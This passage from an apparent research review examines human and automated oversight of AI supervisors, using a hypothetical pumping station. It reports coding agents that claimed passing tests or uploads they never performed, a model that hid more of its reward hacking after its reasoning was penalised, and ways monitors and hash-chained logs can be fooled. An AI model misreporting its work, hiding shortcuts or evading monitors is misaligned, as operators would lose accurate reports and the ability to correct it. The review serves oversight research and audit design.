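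A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is at most weak evidence.

Participants fixed 8 per cent of the defects in the hardest task and 75 per cent in the easiest, so the overall figure of 39 per cent depends on the choice of tasks. One participant said that the tasks felt unimportant and that more serious work would have received more checking.

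Interviews suggest that professionals use similar shortcuts in real work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 16 of whom used coding agents several times a week. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code, an assumption that can let silent defects through. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, and interviews cannot measure how many errors people miss.

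The developers did much of their oversight before the agent acted, by setting rules and working out plans with it. They also watched it live and reviewed the results. An audit trail that starts with the first command would leave out that earlier oversight. At a pumping station, the trail should also record who set the permitted range and who agreed to the plan for the storm.

### Stepping in before the harm is done

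Other experiments have tested people while the agent was still working. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 48 participants who supervised agents on live websites. The experiment compared four strategies, which differed in how much the person delegated and how closely they were involved.

Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's ability to correct such actions as much once they were visible. According to Chen and colleagues, people's interventions depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement, so the available controls were not enough on their own.

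This favours agreeing limits on a sequence of infrastructure actions before it begins. For example, an operator could approve a range of 1.60 to 2.20 metres for the coming storm and ask the supervisor to stop before going outside it. The operator would then face fewer decisions, each of which needed judgement. But the experiment took place on websites, where people can undo many mistakes and are not responsible for infrastructure such as a town's drainage.

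In another experiment with 48 participants, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirmation at intermediate steps with confirmation at the end of a task. Intermediate confirmation reduced completion time by 13.54 per cent, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it. Pausing for a person to check can save time because a mistake found early leaves less to redo. In a water system, confirmation at the end may come too late to be useful, because the pumps have already moved the water.

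*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined manipulative website designs, such as preselected options that cost the user money. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised an agent. However, they were also less aware of the designs, because they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen. An operator who reads the AI's log beside a live process display would have to divide their attention in the same way.

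Companies that build agents have found that constant requests for approval wear down attention, as Mitchell and colleagues describe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both regard this approval fatigue as a central weakness. It also describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. This evidence comes from companies' experience with office and consumer software, so it cannot establish the rate of approval fatigue in control rooms.

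### Control-room simulations

The most relevant control-room experiment used a simulated chemical plant that makes formaldehyde. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, gave all participants alarms, process displays and on-screen procedures. One group also had a box in which an AI system identified the likely cause of a fault and recommended what to do, sometimes with an exact control value. The paper reports 47 participants, but its group sizes of 23 and 25 add up to 48.

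The participants worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each. In one, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. In the third, a fault in temperature control led to a flood of alarms.

The group with AI support reacted sooner, restored the process faster, kept closer to the prescribed actions and reported a lower workload. Final outcomes for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. Eye tracking showed that people with AI support looked more at the suggestion box than at the written procedures.

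The paper is inconsistent about situational awareness, a person's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The abstract reports an increase, but the group results show lower awareness with AI support, and the discussion treats this as a possible drawback. Abbas and colleagues also warn that people may come to rely on the system too much.

The experiment could not test whether people would reject bad advice, because the researchers treated the AI's recommended values as optimal and counted following them as good performance. A participant who copied every number without thinking would therefore have done well, though the same habit would lead to bad decisions in real use when the AI was wrong. Before showing an exact value, the system compared it with a range from a separate model built on expert knowledge, and if the value fell outside that range, it showed only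 the range. This check could keep some bad advice off the screen, but it did not test the participants' own judgment.

Abbas and colleagues also used the plant's records to study the people operating it. A statistical model used process data, alarms and each participant's on-screen actions to predict, with 95.8 per cent accuracy, whether the participant would handle the fault successfully. If the model were as accurate with real operators, software could use the log to call for a second person while there was still time.

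An earlier experiment by Hsieh and colleagues (2012), which Abbas and colleagues summarise, tested a system that helped people identify the right procedure for faults at a nuclear power plant. Among 32 graduate students with a background similar to that of new operators, it reduced both errors and decision time by 25 per cent. Like the formaldehyde experiment, it measured how much the system helped people deal with a fault in the plant, not whether they could find a fault in the system itself.

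For electricity grids, the evidence on how to present options is mostly design reasoning. GridOptions shows operators evidence for and against several plans. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, working in the European research project AI4REALNET, reason that an operator who receives one recommendation can only accept or reject it, whereas choosing between plans draws on the operator's own expertise. They expect this choice to reduce both excessive reliance on AI and excessive distrust of it. An experiment could test that expectation by making one of the plans subtly unsafe and counting how many operators choose it.

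### Whether training protects people from automation bias

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of research that included aviation, Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. This evidence does not support the assumption that trained operators are much less prone to the bias than the office workers and students in most experiments.

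Newer studies disagree. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies of people who used AI to analyse data or make decisions. Some found that people regularly followed incorrect recommendations, while others found little or no such effect. Results for experts in the subject were also mixed. Ziadeh and Knoche thought too few of the studies tested the people who would actually use the system. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, also say that there is limited research on automation bias in modern workplaces that use AI.

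Skill in the underlying task seems to help people find faults. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the results suggest that owners should train operators in the process at least as much as in the AI tool.

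The formaldehyde experiment is inconclusive for control rooms. On average, its participants rated their familiarity with the process industry at 3 out of 5 and with control rooms at 2, so few can have been experienced operators. Among those with AI support, people who knew the industry better tended to prefer the written procedures. Those more familiar with control rooms tended to use the AI's suggestions more and rate them as more helpful, but neither pattern shows who would have caught a mistake.

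Experts may also need a different record. Ziadeh and Knoche report that experts rely less on the explanation of a particular recommendation, because they can judge the case from the raw data, and care more about how the system works in general. If this is true of operators, a proposal to lower a tank level should list the measured level, pump status and forecast before the AI's reason. An auditor who does not know the station might need the explanation more.

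### Early results and long use

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, whereas an operator may work with the same AI for years. Trust, skill and attention can change in that time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found 274 randomised trials of people assisted by algorithms, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 of the 274 (19 per cent) took account of how behaviour might change with repeated use.

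Wang and Baiocchi separate the effects that a short trial tends to mix together. The immediate effect, δ, is the change in outcome when a person receives assistance for the first time. The habituation effect, Δ, is the further change after the person has had assistance on every earlier decision. From these definitions, the total effect τ is their sum:

τ = δ + Δ

Suppose that operators at a pumping station catch 40 per cent of bad proposals when they check coded logs. With readable entries, they catch 60 per cent at first, so the initial benefit, δ, is 20 percentage points. After six months of mostly correct proposals, the operators skim the entries and catch 45 per cent. Habituation has reduced the benefit by 15 points, to 5. A one-afternoon trial would have overstated the lasting benefit by a factor of four.

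Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares people who lose assistance after long use with people who never had it. Measuring it would directly test the argument by Mitchell and colleagues that overseeing AI erodes the skills needed to take over from it. To measure all these effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people assistance throughout and others none, and having the rest start or stop at staggered times. An owner with several control rooms could introduce readable entries in this way, as long as independent protection stayed in place everywhere.

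### Spoken and text clearances in aviation

Aviation offers the closest existing comparison between channels of communication. Air traffic controllers give pilots instructions either by radio or as text over a data link. By radio, the pilot reads the instruction back and the controller listens for mistakes. Over the data link, the pilot sees a message in standard phrases and presses a key to accept or refuse it. On suitably equipped aircraft, the pilot can load a new route from the message straight into the flight computer. The computer then uses as data the same message that the pilot reads as text, much like an AI supervisor's proposal in fixed fields.

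In *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (1993), Cardosi studied recordings from US control centres and found that pilots read back fewer than 1 per cent of spoken clearances incorrectly. The risk of error rises with the number of items in a clearance. Sending clearances as text avoids mishearing, and loading them directly into the aircraft's computer avoids typing errors, but crews can still misread them. According to guidance for flights over the North Atlantic, crews have misread clearances to change altitude at a later time or place and made the change too early. The computer will also follow a wrong route that was loaded correctly, so the pilot still has to compare the loaded route with the one the flight needs.

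Text is usually slower than voice. A pilot can answer a radio call within seconds, but a crew has to notice a text message, read it and often discuss it before replying. One international performance standard for closely spaced aircraft over oceans allows up to 240 seconds for the whole exchange. In busy European airspace, controllers use the data link for routine messages and the radio for anything urgent. A delay of a few minutes would be acceptable for slow supervisory changes to a plant but not for emergency actions.

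Moving from radio to text also means that pilots no longer overhear messages meant for others. On a shared frequency, a crew may learn that an aircraft ahead has met turbulence or that another has received permission to use the same runway. In the early 1990s, Midkiff and Hansman surveyed airline crews about this "party line" information and then tested its use in a flight simulator. Crews made good use of some items but gained little awareness from others, depending partly on their workload and the time available. The information mattered most on or near the airport.

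Outsiders can therefore check a readable message only if they receive it. If an AI supervisor at one pumping station sends its proposals to a single operator, the operator downstream may not learn that more water is coming. The owner could copy selected proposals to neighbouring control rooms, although operators there would then have more to read. The aviation evidence cannot isolate the effect of readability, because the spoken and text clearances are both in language that pilots understand.

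### The missing comparison

No published experiment on AI that runs infrastructure has compared readable records with machine-only interfaces, where the same decisions appear as coded commands. Studies of web and coding agents have compared one readable display with another, and the formaldehyde experiment compared AI advice with no AI advice.

A direct test could use a simulated pumping station, with the same AI supervisor and the same faults for every operator. One group would see coded commands with a decoder, a second would see readable entries, and a third would see the readable entries without the AI's stated reason. The third group would help separate the value of the reason from that of the facts. The researchers would need to count refusals of good proposals as well as bad ones, since an operator who refused everything would catch every fault but make the AI useless.

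The test would have to be much larger than most of the studies so far. Researchers would need about 97 bad proposals for each version of the record to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 60 per cent in the share caught, even if every judgement were independent. If one proposal in 20 were bad, that would mean 1,940 proposals per version, or about 160 hours of simulator time at 12 proposals an hour. Making bad proposals more common would shorten the test, but it would also make people more watchful. In the study of silent defects, one participant checked more thoroughly in the second round after suspecting a trap.

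Routine review and investigation would need separate tests. Reviewers could search a week of records for a repeated fault, and investigators could try to find the cause of a simulated overflow from either the readable or the coded log. Neither task would require decisions while the plant was running, so researchers could give many people the same recorded events without booking a simulator for each.

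## Tests of whether an AI system's written account matches what it did

Some of the errors that people missed in those experiments were in the record, such as a log entry for a pizza side dish that never reached the cart. Researchers have also tested how accurate AI systems' accounts are, mainly the reports that coding agents write after a task and the reasoning traces that language models write during one.

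### Four properties of a written account

An account is legible if a person can follow it, and it has good coverage if it contains every step needed to reach the result. Faithfulness is how closely the stated reasons match the ones that drove the behaviour. Monitorability is how well a reader, human or machine, can detect bad behaviour from the record.

Each property can fail while the other three hold. Suppose the AI supervisor at the hypothetical pumping station proposes at 02:07 to lower the target level to 1.80 metres, but the latest tank reading in its input is from 01:05. A reviewer wants to catch proposals made without a fresh reading.

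| What fails | Content of the supervisor's trace | Why the other properties hold |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Every step and the time of the reading, in shorthand that operators cannot follow | The content is complete and true, and software that knows the shorthand finds the old reading |
| Coverage | The rain warning, the reading and its time, but no calculation leading to 1.80 m | The text is clear and true, and the reviewer notices the old reading |
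| Faithfulness | The reading, its time and a full calculation, although the model really copied 1.80 m from last week's log | The text is clear and sufficient, and the reviewer notices the old reading |
| Monitorability | The reading, its time and the calculation that the model really used, among forty other times and values | The text is clear, complete and true, but the reviewer overlooks 01:05 |

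Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, proposed a simple way to measure legibility and coverage. A language model grades each trace from 0 to 4 on both. Gibberish scores 0 for legibility, and text that is easy to follow and in the user's language scores 4. A trace scores 4 for coverage if it contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer. They checked the grader on traces they had deliberately damaged. Scrambling the text lowered the legibility score, and deleting steps lowered the coverage score.

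Five models scored 97 to nearly 100 per cent of the maximum for legibility and 95 to 99 per cent for coverage on hard science, mathematics and puzzle questions. The group graded traces only for questions that the models had answered correctly, because a model that is confused by a question may write an unclear trace. An infrastructure owner would also want scores for decisions that went wrong, which could be much lower.

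Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three indirect tests. In one, a tester adds a cue that changes the model's answer and checks whether the trace mentions it. At the pumping station, a tester could insert a note that the shift manager prefers 1.80 metres. If the proposals moved towards 1.80 but the traces cited only the rain, the stated reasons would be incomplete.

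Another test alters or removes parts of the trace. If the model relies on those parts, its performance should drop. The last test rewords the trace without changing its apparent meaning. If performance drops, the exact wording carried information that an ordinary reader would not notice. Davies and Bearman ask AI developers to report a set of such tests because no single test detects every kind of unfaithful reasoning.

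Researchers measure monitorability by giving a reader cases it has not seen and comparing its verdicts with a baseline. The baseline matters because bad behaviour is usually rare. If one proposal in 20 is bad, a reader that approves everything is right 95 per cent of the time.

### What coding agents leave out of their reports

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' reports with logs of what the agents did. They used 5,851 sessions in which developers worked on their own projects. The software around the agent logged each of the 355,942 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, as it happened. A language model extracted the claims from each report, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one logged action.

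On average, a report referred to 9.4 per cent of the logged actions. A language model was given only the report and asked to list the types of action the agent had taken. Its lists scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match with the log. Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's work than in other sessions.

The figure of one in eleven mostly reflects how short the reports were compared with the logs. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Since each claim could match only one action, even an honest report of that length would have covered only about 7 per cent of the log. A useful summary also leaves out most routine steps.

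Claims with no matching action are more worrying, but the study gives no reliable rate for them. A language model found no support in the log for 35.3 per cent of all claims. The researchers checked 99 of its verdicts by hand and found support for only 36 claims, whereas the model had found support for 66. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore treat 35.3 per cent as a lower bound and draw no further conclusion from it. The hand-checked sample cannot give a better rate, because the researchers drew it from claims that simple matching rules had failed to settle and balanced it across the model's verdicts.

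One AI agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files. Another reported uploading its changes, but its last command had only checked their status. Both agents claimed an outcome without taking the action that would have produced or confirmed it. The equivalent at a pumping station would be an AI system writing "level target confirmed at 1.80 metres" without reading the value back from the controller.

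The study also examined whether reports drift towards the agent's original plan. Agents had stated a recoverable plan in 2,646 sessions, and on average they abandoned 28 per cent of its steps. For a report *R*, a plan *P* and a log *L*, the researchers calculated

drift = LCS(*R*, *P*)/|*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*)/|*R*|

Here |*R*| is the number of steps in the report, and LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two records share in the same order. Suppose the AI supervisor plans to read the level, lower the set point and test the standby pump. It skips the test but reports all three steps. The report shares all three steps with the plan but only two with the log, so the drift is 1 − 2/3, or +1/3.

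Drift was zero in the median session and rose as the agent departed further from its plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Part of this correlation comes from the formula. When the log contains the whole plan in order, any series of steps that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so drift cannot be positive. However, drift does not have to be positive when an agent abandons its plan, and reports in the sessions with the largest departures tended to resemble the plan more than the log.

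An agent's own report may therefore be unreliable when the agent has improvised, as it might during an unusual storm. Departures from the plan did not predict whether the developer later made corrections, so they were not in themselves a sign of bad work. A reviewer who finds a large departure should read the log for that period before deciding whether anything went wrong.

### Models that read other models' reasoning

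An owner with thousands of traces will want software to read them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as readers of 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 hard physics questions. The solutions came from three leading models, and all the mistakes were genuine. Physicists and other language models looked for the first false step in each, and the lead author settled disagreements. The answer and reasoning were both right in 130 solutions, the answer was wrong in 83, and the answer was right despite a false step in 24.

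The group scored readers by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of flawed solutions that a reader flags and the share of sound ones that it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. Readers averaged 0.64 when they were not given the correct answer, with a range from 0.53 to 0.84, and 0.80 when they were. Checking only whether the final answer was correct, without reading the reasoning, would have scored 0.89.

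Knowing the correct answer helped readers only when a solution's answer was wrong, raising the share of those solutions they flagged by 30 percentage points. Among the 24 solutions with a right answer but a false step, the share flagged fell by 8 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers then gave seven of the readers false official answers. When the official answer matched a solution's own wrong answer, the share of solutions flagged fell to 39 percentage points below the level with no official answer. In 98 of 177 cases, a reader that had previously found the exact false step now passed the solution. Strong readers were just as vulnerable, and Fable 5, the best of them, went from flagging 83 per cent of these solutions to 19 per cent. When a false official answer contradicted a sound solution, readers flagged the solution much more often and usually blamed a correct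 step.

A plant has no answer key, but part of a log entry may work like one. A reader that sees the field "Limits checked: within" might judge the reasoning less strictly, though nobody has tested this. A cautious owner could have the reader judge the inputs and reasoning before seeing the results of the checks, then judge them again afterwards, and keep both verdicts. The first verdict matters because some readers in the physics test withdrew correct flags after learning that the answer was right.

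False alarms would also take up reviewers' time. When Fable 5 was not given the correct answer, it flagged 73 per cent of flawed physics solutions and 4 per cent of sound ones. At those rates, if one in 20 of a station's 2,016 weekly decisions were flawed, reviewers would receive about 73 correct alerts and 75 false ones, and about 28 flawed decisions would go unflagged. Control decisions may be easier or harder to judge than physics problems, so an owner would need to measure the rates on its own records.

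### Separate evidence for faithfulness and monitorability

Good evidence that a trace is faithful does not show that a reader can use it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, using models that analysed computer code for security faults. They found a pattern in one model's internal activity linked to the step of identifying a fault. Suppressing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the stated step influenced the answer.

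A jury of three language models then graded the analyses. The jurors had the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer, but only 42 per cent of their grades for that model were right. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53 per cent. Across three models, the jury rejected only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. In one case, all three jurors accepted a claimed memory overflow that could not occur. Two human graders agreed with each other moderately well, so it was possible to grade the analyses with some consistency.

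Li and colleagues gave a model a quiz with added hints attributed to an authority. On a small set of cases, a monitoring model correctly identified which answers had changed, but a rule that looked only at the final answers did equally well. Seven analyses of the quizzed model's internal activity failed to isolate a compact cause. The monitor's success was therefore not evidence that the traces were faithful, or even that the monitor needed them.

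Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about oversight should state which property they tested, which kind of trace they used and which links they assumed. The kind of trace matters to an owner because some suppliers provide only a summary of the model's reasoning, and a summary can leave out doubts and corrections that would have alerted a reader.

### When the reasoning adds to the answer

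Davies and Bearman use "uplift" to mean the improvement in detection when a reader sees the reasoning as well as the actions. Developers can measure it by comparing readers that see only the actions, only the reasoning, or both.

Tests at a plant should also compare the reader with ordinary checking software. If the AI supervisor proposes 1.00 metre when the permitted range starts at 1.20, a limit check catches the error and the reasoning adds nothing. Software can also catch the old tank reading by comparing two times. The reasoning becomes useful when the inputs are sound and the command is within limits, but the model has misinterpreted the inputs, for example by applying a rain warning for a neighbouring district to this station.

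A model's reasoning trace can show behaviour that its score does not. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, describes a model that gamed a real training task that required it to repair code. The model's written reasoning revealed what it was doing.

The physics test gave less encouraging results for ordinary mistakes. When the final answer was right, and so could not reveal errors, readers without the official answer averaged 0.59 at separating sound from flawed reasoning, which is close to guessing. Many of the errors they missed were harmless, though. In 22 of the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, the false step did not undermine the argument for the answer.

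### What happened when a penalty fell on written reasoning

Training can make a model's written reasoning look better while its behaviour gets worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

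Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from a training run in which a penalty could affect the model's reasoning. Over the course of training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, open discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention them less often.

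If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. A reviewer who counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement. The traces were still somewhat useful, because the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts.

This was one small run, but other developers have made the same mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for several such accidents. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's run as an example of why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

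An owner who asks a supplier for tidy explanations could unintentionally create the same pressure. For example, operators might rate the supervisor's reasoning, and the supplier might train the next version on their ratings. If operators give low marks to traces full of doubts, missing readings and abandoned options, the model can earn higher marks by leaving these out, without making better decisions.

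Even a request in the prompt might have some effect, because newer models have more control over how they write their reasoning. Forkast reports that a measure of this ability rose from 16.1 per cent in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 per cent in GPT-6 Astra.

The owner can get tidy entries more safely by having software fill in the fixed fields and a separate program summarise the raw trace for operators, while the log keeps the original. The contract can prohibit the supplier from rewarding or penalising the trace during training and require it to disclose any instance where it did so by accident. The contract can also call for faithfulness scores from before and after training, as Davies and Bearman recommend, so that any decline is visible.

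### Hard tasks and routine decisions

The best reason to expect informative traces is that hard tasks often force a model to write down its reasoning. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next token, so if a problem needs a longer chain of steps, the model has to write intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of the computation, and a model that left out the important steps would probably fail. Emmons and colleagues chose difficult questions for this reason, and the high scores they reported for legibility and coverage fit the argument.

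*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls readable reasoning a promising but imperfect opportunity for oversight, and warns that it may be fragile. Results from 2026 support this warning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is substantially less monitorable than earlier models. According to Davies and Bearman, Astra can also complete many more tasks without any written reasoning. Google found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, although its reasoning remained legible and informative.

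These findings are consistent with the earlier scores, which measured whether people could follow the reasoning on hard questions, not whether a reader could detect bad behaviour. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text, and suggests the problem may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

Much of routine control is simple enough for a model to do without written reasoning. Coordinating pumps at several stations through a storm may require pages of working, but lowering one tank before rain probably does not. The model may therefore choose a tank level of 1.80 metres first and write the justification afterwards. Traces would then be more informative for the few difficult plans than for the routine entries that make up most of the log.

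An owner can test whether the model needs its written reasoning by replaying past decisions with that reasoning switched off, if the supplier allows it. If the proposals stay the same, the model did not need the text to reach them. The stated reasons could still be true, but the owner cannot assume so on the grounds that the task was too hard to do without writing them out.

### Logging actions and treating reasons as testimony

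The system that executes an action should log it, as the command software can at the pumping station. The tank's sensor should supply the later water level, because a successful command does not guarantee that the water went down. The AI supervisor should not be able to edit either record.

The model's reasons belong in a separate field, labelled as the model's statement and kept in their original wording. They can help an investigator decide what to examine, but they do not prove what happened. If the supervisor wrote that it lowered the target because of a rain warning, the investigator can check whether the warning was in its input and whether the calculation leads to 1.80 metres. If the same model version is still available, the investigator can also rerun the decision several times without the warning. If the model keeps proposing 1.80 metres, the warning was probably not the reason.

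For routine review, software can compare each action the AI claims with the execution log and flag claims that have no matching entry. Claims about outcomes need a stricter test. "Target confirmed" should count only if the log contains the value read back, and "tank lowered" only if the sensor later recorded the lower level. The execution log can also be wrong, for instance when the software uses an outdated register map, so important actions need a second, independent record.

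## Prototypes of complete and tamper-evident logs

An execution log helps an investigator only if nobody has secretly changed it. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that most agents keep a simple log file, which malicious tools can overwrite. They recommend append-only storage, which allows additions but not edits, or a tamper-evident log, which reveals any later change or deletion.

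### A chain of three entries

Tamper-evident logs rely on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. The widely used SHA-256 function, for example, turns a file of any length into 64 hexadecimal characters. It is designed so that changing one letter of the file gives an unrelated fingerprint, and so that nobody can construct a different file with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each entry also contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions from a separate machine, computes the fingerprint *h* of entry number *i* as

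*h*(*i*) = SHA-256(*h*(*i* − 1), *i*, *e*(*i*))

where *e*(*i*) is the entry's content. Every fingerprint therefore depends on all earlier entries. The change at the invented pumping station could produce this chain, with made-up fingerprints shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:07:10, AI supervisor proposes 1.80 m | 0000 | 7c1e |
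| 2 | 02:09:41, operator with badge 118 approves 1.80 m | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | 02:10:05, controller reads back 1.80 m | a94b | 3f60 |

Suppose someone later changes badge 118 to badge 204, so that another operator takes the blame. An auditor who recomputes the fingerprint of entry 2 gets d217 instead of a94b. The forger could store d217 in entry 2, but entry 3 would still contain a94b. Correcting entry 3 changes that entry's fingerprint from 3f60 to 58ce. A computer can make these corrections through a whole log in moments, and the rewritten chain then shows no mismatches.

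Digital signatures make such a forgery harder. The logging software signs each fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. But an intruder who controls the logging computer may find the secret key there, and the owner may already have it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades logs from level 0 (no protection) through append-only and chained logs to level 3 (signed), which anyone with the secret key can still rewrite.

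A checkpoint held by another party protects against this. If the owner sends the latest fingerprint, 3f60, to a regulator at 02:15, a chain later rewritten to end in 58ce will not match it. The mismatch shows that someone changed the log, but an investigator needs a copy stored elsewhere to see the original entries. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that if one organisation has sole control of a log, outsiders still have to trust that organisation.

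Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested what tampering each layer detects. They edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 simulated events. The chain alone revealed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, but missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contained its fingerprint. Grouping entries into batches of 100, each with a combined fingerprint, revealed those changes too. Only outside checkpoints revealed a fork, in which the log's keeper shows different histories to different readers.

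An intruder can rewrite anything logged since the last checkpoint. If a system logs one event a second and sends a checkpoint after every 100 events, less than two minutes of entries are exposed at any time. An AI supervisor that logs one decision every five minutes would take more than eight hours to log 100 decisions, so its owner should send checkpoints at fixed time intervals instead.

Bindschaedler and colleagues posted their checkpoints on a public blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network. They accept that a timestamping service or shared log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties already agree on an auditor. An infrastructure owner with a regulator usually has an agreed auditor.

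### False records in a valid chain

A hash chain protects whatever the logging software writes, including falsehoods. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its log and made its harness, the software that runs the agent and writes the log, record false information. The harness left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never wrote in another 14, and the chain still verified in all 28.

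Logs can also lose events without any tampering. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sent several, SWE-agent refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. This and a similar fault left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model. A plant log with the same fault would omit refused commands and make the AI look more reliable than it is.

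Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs and asked three language models whether anyone had tampered with them. Two models recognised 49 per cent of the altered logs. The third recognised 85 per cent but also raised false alarms on 42 per cent of the clean logs. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, recognised 37 per cent of the altered logs.

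*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that reading an agent's log alone cannot establish that the log is complete. The proof compares a history in which the AI makes three approved changes with one in which it makes the same three, then makes a fourth without approval and leaves it out of the log. Both histories produce identical logs, signatures and checkpoints. Any check that uses only these records must therefore give the same result for both, so it cannot establish that every change was approved.

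### Comparing the log with records the AI does not write

A test for completeness therefore needs a second record from a source that the AI doesn't control. Dai and colleagues kept one outside the harness, covering all traffic between the harness and the model, every process the harness started and every file it changed. Software then checked the agent's log against this record for missing events and for entries with no match, which were false or altered.

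The method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on clean logs in 84 runs with a model that the group had not used when writing the comparison rules. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but the rules the group had fixed in advance wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean logs. The group reduced that number to one by adding exemptions after the test. An owner should expect to make similar adjustments when first comparing an agent's log with plant records.

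All these runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes. At the pumping station, the second record could be a network capture, which copies every message passing a point on the network. Suppose the AI supervisor's log lists three writes to register 41 overnight but the capture contains four. Either the log is missing a write or something other than the supervisor sent the extra one. A write that appears only in the log suggests a false entry, a command that never left the supervisor, or a gap in the capture. If both records contain the write with different values, the interpreting software may be faulty, or someone may have altered the command in transit.

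The capture may not show who sent the fourth write, because a Modbus message doesn't identify its sender. Zhao's worked example has the same problem. An email gateway shows four messages from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists three, and a person may have used the account to send the unlisted one. The owner of the pumping station can avoid much of this uncertainty by giving the AI its own gateway, capturing traffic there and blocking every other route from the AI to the controller.

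The plant's data archive is a weaker check on commands because it records values only at intervals. If it stores the set point once a minute and the AI changes the set point for 20 seconds, the archive has a one-in-three chance of recording the change. But it also stores the tank level, which shows whether the command had any physical effect.

The second record must get its data by a separate route. Dai and colleagues tested a harness that changed a failed software test into a pass before either the model or the log received the result. The captured model traffic contained the same false result, so comparing it with the log revealed no discrepancy. The record of processes on the computer exposed the falsehood in all 11 runs where the harness hid a failure. Similarly, software at the pumping station could give the supervisor a false tank level and log the same false level. An archive would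 expose the difference if it received readings directly from the sensor, but not if it received them through the same software.

### What each entry needs

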